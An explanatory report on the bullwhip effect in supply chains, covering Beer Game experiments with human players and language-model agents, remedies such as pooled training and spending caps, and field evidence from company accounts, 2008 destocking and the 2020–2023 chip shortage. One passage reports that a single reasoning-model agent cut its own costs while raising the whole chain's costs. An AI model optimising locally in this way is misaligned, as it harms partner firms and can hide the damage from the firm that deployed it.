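The reserve also seems to have made players calmer. The typical player tried to close 26 percent of a stock gap each week, compared with 47 percent in the basic game, although the difference could be chance. Croson and colleagues compare this to driving. A driver who follows the car ahead too closely has to brake hard whenever it slows, while one with more room can ease off the accelerator.

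Distrust can't be the whole explanation. In a further version, each person played with three computer programs and knew that all three would follow the best rule. Orders became much steadier, with a standard deviation of 1.7 compared with 3.9 for retailers in the basic game. Yet only 9 of the 40 people ordered 4 cases every week, and 69 percent had departed from 4 before anything changed. Players whose rule the researchers could estimate typically counted just 14 percent of their goods on order, even though they had no good reason to doubt that their suppliers would fill the orders.

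### Is the chain at fault, or the players?

Lee and colleagues gave four reasons for a sensible firm to amplify demand, and the constant-demand game removes all of them. It has no rationing, fixed ordering costs or price changes, and the players have nothing to forecast. The swings that remain must come from the players, so error-free ordering can't be the only cause of the bullwhip effect.

The structure of the chain still matters, because without a delivery delay there would be no goods on order to forget. Sterman also noticed that his teams' swings looked much alike even though individual players' values of a and b differed widely. Replacing one ordinary player with another would probably change little, but shortening the delay or showing players the goods on order as part of their stock might change a lot.

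Neglect of goods on order doesn't fully explain the size of the swings either. Croson and colleagues simulated the constant-demand game with four identical players who had the median settings from the basic game. The chain oscillated, but its costs were $1,650, less than a fifth of what the median team spent. Part of the difference comes from players who were far more aggressive than the median. About a fifth of players also appear to have hoarded, raising their targets when large orders came in or deliveries slowed. Hoarding would make sense if buyers were competing for scarce goods, but players in this game had no competitors.

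These experiments can't show how much of the amplification in real supply chains comes from mistakes, because they were designed to exclude the other causes. Sterman doubted that real managers forget what they have ordered. He thought the error was more likely across a whole market, where each firm knows its own orders but not how much its competitors have ordered or are building.

### Students and managers

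Most of these players were students. Croson and Donohue also ran their known-demand game with 20 members of a logistics managers' association. They dropped one team of four, which had the worst result, because two of its players had colluded. Of the remaining 16 managers, 15 gave too little weight to goods on order. Their swings were smaller, though, with the factory's orders varying 2.3 times as much as the retailer's, compared with 5.4 times for the students.

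With only four teams of managers, it's still unclear whether professionals amplify less. The managers ordered more steadily, but that could be because they weren't paid and many already knew the game. The same neglect appeared among them and in Sterman's mixed group of students and executives, so it isn't limited to undergraduates.

### What the game leaves out

Prices never change in the Beer Game, so they can't reduce demand in a shortage or increase it in a glut, and players can't buy early in expectation of a price rise. Each player has one supplier and one customer. In a real shortage, a firm might find another source, which would relieve the pressure, or place the same order with several suppliers and cancel all but one, which would add to it. No contracts limit how much the players' orders can change from week to week, and players can't call a supplier to ask what is going on. Real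 managers have more time and information than the players, but Sterman points out that their information is often late or contradictory and that they have many other decisions to make.

The game's largest omission may be experience. A swing in Sterman's game lasted about 21 weeks and play stopped after 36, so his players never saw two complete swings, while a purchasing manager may live through many. Croson and colleagues doubt that more experience would be enough to end the problem, because a manager who has been through several swings may conclude that suppliers and customers are unreliable and order a larger reserve the next time.

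## Experiments with AI agents in the Beer Game

People learn from playing the Beer Game, so researchers can observe a team's first attempt only once. They can repeat a first attempt with AI agents, because every game can start from the same model with no memory of earlier games. If customer demand and the rules also stay the same, any difference between two games comes from the agents' own decisions.

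### Thirty identical games

Long and colleagues put a separate copy of one language model in each of the four positions. Every week, each agent received a prompt with its stock, backlog, incoming order, last order and last delivery, along with the delays and the costs per case, and replied with the number of cases to order. Customers bought 4 cases a week and then 8 from week 5, as in Sterman's game. The researchers ran thirty 25-week games with each model. In the table, spread is the standard deviation of total cost as a percentage of the mean.

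| | Mean cost | Spread | Worst game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |

Qwen-3 4B did best, although it has only 4 billion parameters. Two other models, Phi-4 and a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. A model with a small spread can still perform poorly. In 20-week games, GPT-4o mini had a spread of only 13 percent, but its average cost was $7,093, more than three times that of GPT-5 mini.

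Extending the game from 20 weeks to 25 nearly doubled GPT-5 mini's average cost, from $2,142 to $3,927. Seven student teams continued from week 20 to week 25. Costs rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.1 for six of them and by a factor of nearly 13 for the other. The swings were still continuing when play stopped, so a short game understates what they would cost a firm that never stops ordering.

### Which people the agents beat

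For comparison, Long and colleagues used games played by 12 cohorts of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people in all. They excluded one team that had spent $208,920. The others averaged $3,207 over 20 weeks, and GPT-5 mini's average was a third lower. The best set-up, a Qwen model with a spending cap and access to customer sales, averaged $652, about 80 percent lower than the students. (The text attributes this result to Qwen-3 4B, but the appendix labels the runs as Qwen2.5 3B.)

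A few teams with very high costs raised the students' average. Costs for the 11 teams ranged from $696 to $8,785, with a median of $1,735, which is less than GPT-5 mini's mean. This suggests that GPT-5 mini beat the students on average mainly by avoiding very high costs, although a median and a mean are not directly comparable.

How well AI agents compare with people also depends on which people played. GPT-5 mini's cost of $3,927 was well below the $6,239 average for six Georgia Tech teams but nearly double the $2,028 average for Sterman's teams. Costs per case were the same in both human games, but Sterman's teams played for about 36 weeks and the Georgia Tech teams for only 25. The Georgia Tech researchers also excluded a seventh team, which spent $79,879. Sterman's sample favoured the better teams, and the two games may have differed in starting stock or delays.

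The students' costs also varied more than the agents'. Even without the excluded team, the spread over 25 weeks was about 90 percent. But that spread is between different people, and a firm can find out which of its managers orders sensibly and keep that person in the job, whereas all thirty of an agent's games came from the same model with the same instructions.

### Agent bullwhip

Long and colleagues introduced the term agent bullwhip for this kind of unreliability, in which differences between repeated runs of AI agents with the same setup grow along a supply chain and over time. They calculate the variance across the thirty runs of one firm's order in one week, such as the distributor's in week 15. Agent bullwhip occurs when this variance is larger for a supplier than for its customer in the same week, or when it increases from one week to the next at the same firm.

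The ordinary bullwhip effect refers to variation in orders within a single run. A factory that ordered 5 cases one week and 80 the next, in the same sequence in every run, would have a large bullwhip effect but no agent bullwhip, because its orders would not vary between runs. Its supplier could prepare for the pattern.

With Qwen-3 4B, agent bullwhip appeared both along the supply chain and over time. If an agent orders a few extra cases in week 3 of one run, its stock, backlog and goods on order will differ from those in other runs in later weeks, so it will face different decisions. The agents did not converge as the game continued, even though they received feedback on their costs.

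Long and colleagues divide the total variance of an order into a demand part and a decision part:

variance of orders = variance of the average order across demand patterns + average variance between runs with the same demand pattern

Suppose a factory faces two equally likely patterns of customer demand. Under the first, it is equally likely to order 10 or 30 cases, and under the second, 30 or 50. The average order is 20 cases under the first pattern and 40 under the second, so differences in demand contribute 100 to the variance in orders. Within each pattern, orders are 10 cases above or below the average, so variation in the factory's decisions contributes another 100, for a total of 200. Better sales forecasts could reduce the variance from demand but not the variance from decisions.

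The decision part can grow along a chain, as the demand part does. In the researchers' mathematical model, four firms use the order-up-to rule with exponential smoothing, and each makes a random error in its target every week. A target that is 5 cases too high raises this week's order by 5 and lowers next week's by 5, because the extra goods are already on order when the target returns to normal. The next firm treats both disturbances as changes in demand.

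The table applies their formulas to firms whose target is three weeks' forecast sales. It assumes that customer demand and each firm's errors have a variance of 1. The figures are lower bounds on the variance of orders.

| | Shop | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest week has a weight of 1/3: demand part | 4.2 | 17.6 | 74 | 311 |
| Latest week has a weight of 1/3: decision part | 2 | 10.4 | 46 | 194 |
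| Latest week has a weight of 1/20: demand part | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Latest week has a weight of 1/20: decision part | 2 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 12.8 |

Slower forecasts reduce both parts of the variation, but the demand part far more. A firm that slows its forecasts may therefore find that most of the remaining variation comes from its own agents. The model assumes that errors are independent from week to week and from firm to firm, which may not be true of four copies of the same language model. Long and colleagues use the model to explain how errors accumulate and do not claim that the agents follow an order-up-to rule.

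In the experiments described so far, demand was identical in every run, so all the differences between runs came from the agents' decisions. But demand changed once during each run, and the agents might have been steady without that shock. Another experiment therefore held demand at 4 cases every week. Orders still differed between runs, modestly near the retailer and more widely toward the factory and later in the game. People behaved similarly when Croson and colleagues held demand at 4 cases, but those players knew in advance that it would never change.

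### Why voting did not help

A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask it the same question several times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this for every order, first with 10 answers and then with 100. Orders still differed widely between runs, and extreme orders still occurred.

They conclude that the agents' errors are systematic, so asking the agents again only repeats the errors. This explains why voting did not improve the orders, but it does not explain why the runs still differed, because all thirty would be equally bad if the same error won every vote.

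Near-ties in the vote could explain the remaining differences between runs. If a model facing a backlog answered "8" in 40 percent of cases, "20" in 38 percent and something else in the rest, 20 would win a vote over 100 answers about four times in ten. One run could then continue with an order of 8 and another with 20, and the supply chain would enlarge the difference. Long and colleagues similarly conclude from a theoretical analysis that voting fails unless it removes nearly all the randomness from each decision.

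### Training on one stage's costs

Since voting left the agents' ordering habits unchanged, Long and colleagues next trained Qwen-3 4B on simulated games using Group Relative Policy Optimization, a form of reinforcement learning. The model plays a group of games, and training makes decisions that did better than the group average more likely. A penalty keeps the trained model close to the original.

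The experiments compared four ways of scoring an agent's decisions. Scores were based on either the whole chain's costs or only the agent's own. Within a game, either all of an agent's decisions received the same score, or each was scored on the costs from the week it was made onward. The best results came from scoring each decision on the agent's own costs from that week to the end of the game.

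Suppose the model plays four games, and the wholesaler's costs from week 10 onward are $200, $300, $300 and $400. The average is $300 and the standard deviation is about $71. The wholesaler's week 10 order therefore scores (300 − 200)/71, or about +1.4, in the first game, zero in the middle two, and about −1.4 in the last. The program makes the same calculation for every week and every position, then uses all the scores to update a single model that plays all four positions.

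After this training, mean cost fell from $1,585 to $952, the spread from 26 to 13 percent, and the cost of the worst of thirty games from $2,847 to $1,353. The training games used random demand, with averages between 5 and 20 cases a week, so the model had not simply memorized the test's single jump from 4 to 8 cases. But the test used the same four-firm chain as the training, and the paper reports no test on a chain with a different structure.

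Long and colleagues then trained a separate model for each position, using only that position's costs. These agents did worse than the untrained model and still placed extreme orders late in the game.

The paper attributes the success of the pooled training to system-wide cost information. But in the best-performing version, the wholesaler's reward includes only the harm that its orders cause to the wholesaler itself, for example when large orders empty the distributor's warehouse and delay the wholesaler's later deliveries. It leaves out the costs that those orders cause at the factory. The reward thus looks much like the one in the separate training. The difference is that in pooled training a single model learns from all four positions, so a better habit learned in one position immediately applies in the others. Each separately trained model learns from only a quarter of the decisions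 and has to adapt to three partners whose habits are also changing.

To copy this result, firms would have to put their order records and costs into one training run and then use the same model, though they would not have to agree on a single measure of the whole chain's cost. Independent firms that bargain with one another over prices may be reluctant to share their data and a model.

### Spending caps

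A spending cap requires no training. Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget, and the program didn't allow orders that cost more than the agent had left. The table compares the remedies using Qwen-3 4B in 25-week games.

| | Mean cost | Spread | Worst game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Spending cap | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Pooled training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

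The cap on order size reduced the spread about as much as training did, but it saved less money. The cap stops an agent from overreacting with an order of 200 cases but doesn't teach the agent to account for goods already on the way. Adding a cap to the trained model brought only small further gains because that model rarely placed orders the cap would block.

A cap also cut mean cost for other models in 20-week games, by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini, 39 percent for GPT-4o mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. It cut the Qwen model's mean cost by only 3 percent over 20 weeks, compared with 22 percent over 25, perhaps because that model's most extreme orders came late.

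The researchers set each budget cap at twice the total customer demand for the game, which a firm would not know in advance. Customers buy 184 cases over 25 weeks, so an agent could buy 368 if each case uses one unit of budget. By the same rule, a firm that expected sales to stay at 4 cases a week would have set the cap at 200, only 16 cases above what customers bought. If sales had risen to 12 cases a week instead of 8, customers would have wanted 268 cases, and that cap would have caused a shortage.

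### What the agents know and what they are told

Other researchers disagree about whether agents order more steadily when they can see more of the chain. Jiang and colleagues ran 32 games of 20 weeks for each set-up, with random demand between 0 and 8 cases. They compared two models that answer without extended reasoning (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1) with two reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5). All four models amplified orders along the chain, but letting each agent see every firm's stock and backlog reduced costs and order swings for each model.

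| | Cost, own stock visible | Cost, all stocks visible | Median order variance, own stock visible | Median order variance, all stocks visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $751 | $585 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $487 | $407 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | $642 | $586 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | $567 | $412 | 13.9 | 11.9 |

The two groups of students in the replication of Croson and Donohue's experiment had median variances of 20.5 and 30.9 without shared data, so typical AI players were somewhat steadier than typical students. The average variances differed far more, with values between 29 and 58 for the AI players and in the thousands for the students, because a few students placed enormous orders and no agent did.

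*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) reached a different conclusion about sharing stock data. It tested 11 models on the same experiment, and only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini reproduced the result that sharing this data reduces swings in orders. In some games, the agents near the customer used the data sensibly, but those further up the supply chain still destabilized the chain.

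Part of this disagreement comes from the standard of proof. Zhang and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01. Only one of the four models in Jiang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3, would have met that standard on their test of typical order variance, and neither group of students would have. But DeepSeek-V3 failed Zhang and colleagues' test, so the set-up must matter as well.

The prompts differed in at least two ways. Jiang and colleagues asked their agents to reason step by step before answering, while Zhang and colleagues limited the length of answers and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning in their main tests. When Jiang and colleagues gave agents access to everyone's stock, they also told them to use the information to "make globally optimal decisions", an instruction that agents without the data did not receive. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the change of goal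 rather than the information.

Long and colleagues found that the results depended on which information the agents received. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week reduced cost by 18 percent for GPT-5 mini, 25 percent for Llama 4 Maverick and 38 percent for GPT-4o mini. Adding five weeks of sales history and an analysis of its volatility raised GPT-4o mini's saving to 69 percent, but the stronger models did worse than with the current week's sales alone. Data on stocks and goods on order helped little and often increased the swings. The last result conflicts with that of Jiang and colleagues. The two studies used different models, demand patterns and instructions, and it is not yet known which difference is responsible.

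Small changes in prompt wording can also have large effects, and a change that lowers one model's costs can raise another's. When Long and colleagues asked agents to minimize a weighted average of backlog and holding costs instead of total costs, GPT-4o mini's cost fell by 44 percent. Their cost table shows increases of 22 percent for GPT-5 mini and 70 percent for the Qwen model, although they describe the effect on more advanced models as negligible.

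Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, varied only the attitude to risk in the prompt. Agents told to avoid risk amplified orders the most, followed by those told to accept risk and then those told to be neutral. The risk-avoiding agents ordered extra to avoid running out, and their suppliers received the extra orders as demand. The risk-accepting agents let their stock run down and then replaced it in bursts.

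The result for cautious agents is compatible with Croson and colleagues' finding that a reserve of stock steadied the orders of human players. Those players had the reserve from the start, whereas the cautious agents had to order theirs from suppliers, and those orders disturbed the supply chain. A firm that wants its agents to hold more stock could build it up slowly before handing over control.

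### One strong agent in a weak chain

Giving one firm a better model does not necessarily improve the whole supply chain. Jiang and colleagues replaced a single agent with a reasoning model and left the other three unchanged. When the new agent was the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory, its costs fell but the chain's total costs rose. A reasoning model at the retailer, which sees real customer demand, brought a modest improvement. Costs were lowest when all four firms used reasoning models and shared their stock data.

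The researchers blame short-sightedness and self-interest. The evidence for short-sightedness is strong, since agents in every set-up gave less weight to goods on order than to stock, as people do. Self-interest is harder to infer from these games, because the agents were prompted to minimize cost and, when data wasn't shared, to rely solely on local information. An agent that lowers its own costs at its suppliers' expense may be doing the task it was given. A firm that bought such an agent would have difficulty seeing the problem, because its own accounts would show lower costs.

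Skill at a simpler task is also a poor guide to performance in the Beer Game. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on several inventory problems. In one, a single seller chooses how much to stock for one period, and people tend to choose amounts too close to average demand. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the only model without this bias, but in the Beer Game it had the highest costs and the largest swings of the five.

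All five models in that study amplified orders. Zhao and colleagues measure amplification by dividing the standard deviation of one firm's orders by that of the firm below it. Gemini's two ratios were 19.2 and 28.6, which when squared give variance ratios of about 370 and 820, the measure most other studies use. Sharing data lowered Qwen-2.5's ratios from 13.8 to 4.5 and from 23.1 to 10.7. It lowered GPT-4o's to nearly zero, but the researchers explain that GPT-4o had started copying its partners' actions, so a low ratio can result from imitation as well as from good ordering.

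### A trial that people won

People outplayed AI agents in a small trial in June 2026, described in *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans* (Happily Labs, 2026). Four AI teams averaged $4,709 in costs over 32 weeks, while two human teams averaged $1,814. Passing every order up the chain unchanged would have cost $1,472. The trial charged twice the usual costs per case, so its dollar figures can't be compared with those from other studies, but its order sizes can. The table gives the largest weekly order at each position, averaged across teams, with Sterman's human teams for comparison.

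| | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI teams | 16 | 32 | 54 | 59 |
| Human teams in the same trial | 9 | 13.5 | 16 | 18 |
| Sterman's human teams | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |

The AI factories' largest orders were more than three times those of the human factories in the trial, but less than twice those of Sterman's human factories. Some of the people in the trial had played before, and with only two human teams, their experience could account for much of the gap.

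The trial's setup also limited the agents. Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's leading model, designed and organized the trial, but a smaller, faster model that the company does not name made the decisions. Each agent saw its stock, the incoming order and the incoming shipment, and carried no strategy over from one week to the next, so it had little chance of allowing for goods it had ordered three weeks earlier. Long and colleagues' prompt at least included the agent's last order.

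Happily Labs suggests that the agents lacked the feedback people get from sharing a room, such as the pace of play and one another's reactions. It presents this as a hypothesis, which the trial did not test. The company sells a product that measures how information moves between employees, so it has an interest in that explanation. It acknowledges that a reasoning model or a different prompt might have produced a very different result.

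### Newer models and simpler rules

The most capable players in these studies were GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both released in 2025, and no study tested a leading model from late 2026. Up to that point, newer models tended to have lower costs. In Long and colleagues' 20-week games, for example, Llama 4 Maverick's costs were 82 percent lower than those of the older Llama 3.3 70B. But GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 still made the underlying error of giving too little weight to goods on order. Today's models may no longer make it, and rerunning the same games would test this.

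A new test should also include an ordinary formula for placing orders. Jiang and colleagues tried a rule that sets a stock target from recent demand and subtracts goods already on order. It produced no statistically significant amplification, whereas every team of language models amplified orders. They also trained two conventional learning programs, and both amplified orders. One of these used a single set of parameters for all four firms, so sharing what the agents learn, as in Long and colleagues' pooled training, does not by itself guarantee steady orders.

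Sterman's simple rule also had lower costs, at $204 over about 36 weeks in his version of the game, compared with $952 over 25 weeks for the trained Qwen model. The games may have differed in some details, and Sterman chose the rule's settings with hindsight, so the true gap is probably smaller. The rule also produces no agent bullwhip, because it always places the same order in the same situation.

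## Field evidence: how much real supply chains amplify

Researchers can see every order in the Beer Game, but real firms keep their order books private. The two main studies of US supply chains therefore inferred orders from sales and inventory data, and their results seem to conflict.

Cachon, Randall and Schmidt (2007), in *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect*, used monthly industry-level data from 1992 to early 2006. They counted an industry as amplifying if the flow of goods into it varied more than its sales. Wholesale industries amplified, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries. Manufacturers' demand was also not much more volatile than retailers' demand, although it should be if swings grow as they move up the supply chain.

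*Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) measured amplification using the accounts of individual companies. After cleaning, the data included 187,901 quarterly records from 4,297 public US firms between 1974 and 2008. Order variance exceeded demand variance by 15.8 percent on average, a bullwhip ratio of about 1.16. The median excess was 6.7 percent, and 65 percent of firms amplified demand variance.

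### Swings that cancel

Part of the disagreement is arithmetic. Suppose an industry consists of two firms, A and B. Both sell 10 units more than usual in each of the first two quarters and 10 fewer in each of the last two. Their orders follow only half of this seasonal swing but also jump up or down by 20 units every quarter, with A's high when B's are low.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Bullwhip ratio |
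|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of each firm | 110 | 110 | 90 | 90 | |
| A's orders | 125 | 85 | 115 | 75 | 4.25 |
| B's orders | 85 | 125 | 75 | 115 | 4.25 |
| Industry sales | 220 | 220 | 180 | 180 | |
| Industry orders | 210 | 210 | 190 | 190 | 0.25 |

Each firm more than quadruples the variance of its demand, yet the industry as a whole seems to remove three-quarters of it.

Real firms' orders rarely offset each other so neatly. *Effects of time aggregation, product aggregation, and seasonality in measuring bullwhip ratio* (Ma, Huo and Duan, 2024) proves that if products' sales and orders are unrelated to each other's, pooling the products only averages their ratios, with more weight on those whose demand varies more. The same holds for pooling firms. Amplification disappears from the total when part of demand moves together. Suppose half the variance of each firm's sales is seasonal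 and shared across firms, and the other half is specific to the firm. If firms halve the seasonal variance in their orders and double the rest, each firm's ratio is 1.25. In a total of ten such firms, the seasonal variance is 100 times that of one firm but the rest is only ten times as large, so the ratio falls to 0.64.

When Bray and Mendelson pooled their data by industry, average amplification fell from 15.8 percent for single firms to 5.5 percent for narrowly defined industries, 1.2 percent for broader ones and −1.7 percent for the broadest.

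Which figure matters depends on who the supplier's customers are. A steel mill that supplies a whole industry receives orders close to the industry's total, so the swings of individual firms do cancel out in its orders. A parts maker with one large customer has to cope with that customer's swings, regardless of the industry's total.

### Seasons

Firms know Christmas is coming, so many buy or produce early and let stock absorb the peak. This makes their orders steadier than their sales. The next table separates the seasonal part of Bray and Mendelson's averages from the rest, each as a percentage of demand variance. The two parts don't add up exactly because the researchers trimmed extreme values.

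| | Total amplification | Seasonal part | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | −3.2 | −12.5 | 8.3 |
| Wholesale | 17.8 | −3.6 | 20.2 |
| Manufacturing | 19.6 | −3.9 | 22.2 |
| Mining, oil and gas | 10.0 | −1.8 | 11.3 |

Like other firms, retailers amplify unpredictable changes in demand, but they smooth seasonal changes by even more. Cachon and colleagues similarly found that industries with highly seasonal demand tend to smooth it, while others tend to amplify it. According to Bray and Mendelson, 39 of the 75 industries in that earlier study amplified demand changes when seasonal variation was included in the data, and 61 did when it was removed.

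Seasonally adjusting the data is reasonable for studying how firms react to surprises, but it would mislead a supplier deciding how large a factory to build, because the factory must also meet the seasonal peak.

Surprise may also contribute less to amplification than the Beer Game suggests. Bray and Mendelson used statistical forecasts to estimate how early each firm could have seen a change in demand coming. Changes visible less than three months ahead accounted for 51 percent of the non-seasonal amplification, and changes visible more than nine months ahead for 30 percent. With more detailed forecasts, which were possible only for firms with longer records, the shares were 31 and 55 percent. The exact split is uncertain, but in both estimates much of the amplification came from changes that firms could have seen months ahead.

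### Orders that never reach the accounts

Company accounts show what a firm sold and what it had in stock, but not what it ordered. If a firm sells goods that cost it $100 million in one quarter and its stock rises from $40 million to $55 million, it must have bought or made $115 million worth. Both studies treat this amount as the firm's orders.

The substitution works when suppliers deliver what their customers ask for, but it hides hoarding during a shortage. The ten shops that each ordered 125 units of a scarce product and received 80 would record purchases of 80, and their accounts would not show the inflated orders.

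Stock-outs cause the opposite error, making amplification look too large. A shop with empty shelves sells less than its customers want, so its recorded sales vary less than demand does. Bray and Mendelson checked for this by comparing quarters that firms began with high and low stock. Amplification was 24.3 percent in the quartile with the most starting stock, where firms were least likely to run out, and 13.3 percent in the quartile with the least. Error from stock-outs would have made amplification look larger when stock was low.

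### Days, weeks and quarters

The bullwhip ratio also depends on the length of the period over which orders and sales are totaled. A shop might sell one jar of a product a day on average, with random variation, and order a case of 12 whenever it has sold 12. It never forecasts or overreacts. Its daily orders are usually 0 and occasionally 12, so their variance is 11 times that of daily sales. With four-week totals, the ratio is only about 1.9.

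Data from a Chinese supermarket chain show how large the difference can be in practice. Yao, Duan and Huo analysed the data, and Ma and colleagues reprint them.

| Bullwhip ratio | Daily | Weekly | Four-weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipes | 204 | 132 | 132 |
| Potato chips | 77 | 19 | 12 |
| Juices | 49 | 26 | 29 |
| Facial tissues | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Baby wipes | 10 | 7 | 7 |

Measuring over longer periods usually lowers the ratio, but not always. Ma and colleagues show that the ratio falls only if a firm amplifies the swings within each period more than the swings between periods. At a European store that ordered in cases of 6 to 15, the weekly ratios for six products ranged from 1.3 to 3.0. All six ratios were lowest when measured over four weeks, but those for applesauce and tea bags were higher over two weeks than over one.

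Bray and Mendelson's quarterly data cannot show such short swings. They used monthly industry figures to test whether the length of the period mattered and found little change, from 11.1 percent with monthly totals to 12.6 percent with quarterly ones. But most of the drop in the supermarket data came in going from daily to weekly data, which monthly figures cannot test.

Single products can therefore have high ratios even in firms whose accounts show little variation. For one British dairy product, Petropoulos and colleagues report that production orders varied 7.68 times as much as the retailer's weekly demand. A manager planning tomorrow's lorries needs a daily ratio for one product, but an investor may care only about the company's quarterly total.

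### The destocking wave of 2008

The bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 and credit became scarce. *Destocking, the bullwhip effect, and the credit crisis* (Udenio, Fransoo and Peels, 2015) suggests that firms in many industries then cut their target stocks at the same time to save cash. If so, the crisis combined two of the mechanisms that can enlarge swings: many controllers reacted to the same signal, and each cut reached the next supplier as a fall in demand.

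A small cut in stock at each firm can greatly reduce orders at the far end of a supply chain. Suppose customers keep buying 100 units a week, and each of four firms in a chain decides to reduce its stock by 100 units, one week's sales, over ten weeks. The shop orders 90 units a week. The wholesaler, which now sells 90, orders 80. The distributor orders 70 and the factory 60, so the factory's own suppliers lose 40 percent of their sales although customers are buying as much as before. After ten weeks, orders return to 100. Long chains have a lot of stock to cut, since *Bullwhip Effect on SC* (2016) observes that a whole chain in the computer or pharmaceutical industry may hold more than a year's supply.

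Peels, Udenio and colleagues, in *Lehman Wave shakes the Chemical industry*, describe amplification at the chemical company DSM and in its industry. Construction and similar end markets shrank by 15 percent between 2007 and 2009. The sales volumes of suppliers far up the chain fell by 30 to 50 percent, recovered to about their original level, then fell again.

The recovery helps distinguish destocking from a real loss of customers. If customers buy less for good, a supplier's sales stay down, but destocking reduces sales once by a fixed quantity, so they then recover. The sales a supplier loses beyond those lost to final customers should also match the fall in stock held between the supplier and those customers. This test can show that stocks fell but not why, since a firm may cut its stock because it needs cash or because it expects to sell less, and the second reason is partly a response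 to real demand.

In their research review *The Great Trade Collapse*, Bems, Johnson and Yi conclude that lower spending across the economy as a whole, especially on durable goods, was the main cause of the fall in international trade in 2008 and 2009, and that inventory adjustment probably amplified it. Scarce credit also reduced exports directly. *The Great Trade Collapse of 2008-09* (2010) adds that the fall in trade was typical for a US downturn of that size. A model in which firms hold stock produced larger falls in output and trade than one without, and came close to matching the actual falls in this recession and earlier ones. Destocking therefore seems to have been an ordinary part of recessions rather than specific to the Lehman crisis.

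Firms reacted to the recession in different ways. *Inventory management and the bullwhip effect during the 2007-2009 recession* (2010) found in monthly US data that wholesalers responded late and drastically, while retailers responded quickly and more cautiously. This matches the long-run averages, in which wholesalers amplify and retailers do not. Altomonte, Di Mauro and colleagues (2012) found that trade in parts and materials between companies of the same group fell faster than trade between unrelated firms, and also recovered faster. Companies in one group may learn of each other's plans sooner. This shorter delay would let them finish destocking earlier, but also make them cut at the same moment.

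### Shortage and glut from 2020 to 2023

The semiconductor shortage began with a real increase in demand. As Arief summarizes it, people working from home bought moderately more electronics, and chip buyers responded by placing panic orders and booking the same capacity twice. A glut followed, and by 2023 memory chip prices had fallen by double-digit percentages.

This episode is harder to interpret than the one in 2008. Suppose ten electronics makers each need 10,000 chips and place the full order with two suppliers, intending to cancel one. Each supplier receives orders for 100,000 chips, although the makers need only 100,000 in total. Neither supplier can tell the duplicates from real demand until the cancellations arrive, and by then it may have paid for new capacity.

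The later glut may have come from duplicate orders placed earlier, but it could also have come from buyers who wanted the chips in 2021 and no longer did in 2023, or from new capacity that opened too late. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know which orders firms cancelled and how many devices they sold. Arief's account supports the claim that over-ordering made the shortage worse, but it gives no estimate of how much.

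### What software changed

Some firms automated routine ordering long before AI agents existed. At Ikea, for example, barcode data on sales and stock trigger automatic orders to suppliers, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. The broad studies offer only indirect evidence on whether such systems made orders steadier.

Bray and Mendelson compared the years before and after 1995, when the price of information technology began to fall much faster. Average amplification was a third lower in the later period. Among the 492 firms with long enough records in both periods, it fell by 11.6 percentage points in manufacturing but rose by 17.5 points in wholesale, although the rise could be due to chance. Cachon and colleagues had found that amplification in industry totals was mostly stable over the period they studied. If software caused the fall in manufacturing, it did not have the same effect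 everywhere, and Bray and Mendelson didn't know which firms had adopted it. Changes in products, suppliers or demand could also explain the difference.

The machinery maker Caterpillar began sharing sales data quickly with its suppliers in 2000. Its non-seasonal amplification was about 80 percent of demand variance before then and about 3 percent afterwards. Caterpillar also promised suppliers not to change an order for three months after placing it, but that promise may have come too late to contribute, because the data end in 2008 and press reports of the promise date from 2010. Caterpillar was chosen as an illustration, so its results can't be used to predict how much other companies would gain.

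Petropoulos and colleagues mention two projects closer to automated control, each of which changed how a company ordered. One removed the bullwhip effect from a global supply chain for printer toner, and the other reduced it at a British dairy manufacturer. They also note that the partial-correction rule, which closes only a fraction of the stock gap at a time, can become unstable if its settings are poorly chosen. These projects suggest that a well-designed rule can steady orders in a working business, but they don't show that an ordinary replenishment program does so by default.

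None of this evidence shows what happens when managers override the software. Company accounts don't record whether a person or a program chose an order. Even a log of the program's proposals could mislead. Suppose an order-up-to program has been proposing 100 units every week, and a manager raises one order to 150. The next week, the program proposes 50 to bring stock back to its target. The log shows the program's proposals falling from 100 to 50, although the manager caused the drop. A fair test would be to let managers override the program in randomly chosen stores and compare their orders with those from stores where it runs alone.

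### From the model to the warehouse

Most firms amplify swings in demand, as in the laboratory and formula results, but company accounts show much less amplification. Four firms in a row, each with the average ratio of 1.16, would multiply the variance of customer demand by about 1.8, while the four firms in the moving-average example multiplied it by at least 72.7. Much of that gap arises because the formula describes weekly orders for one product, while the accounts describe quarterly purchases of everything a company sells.

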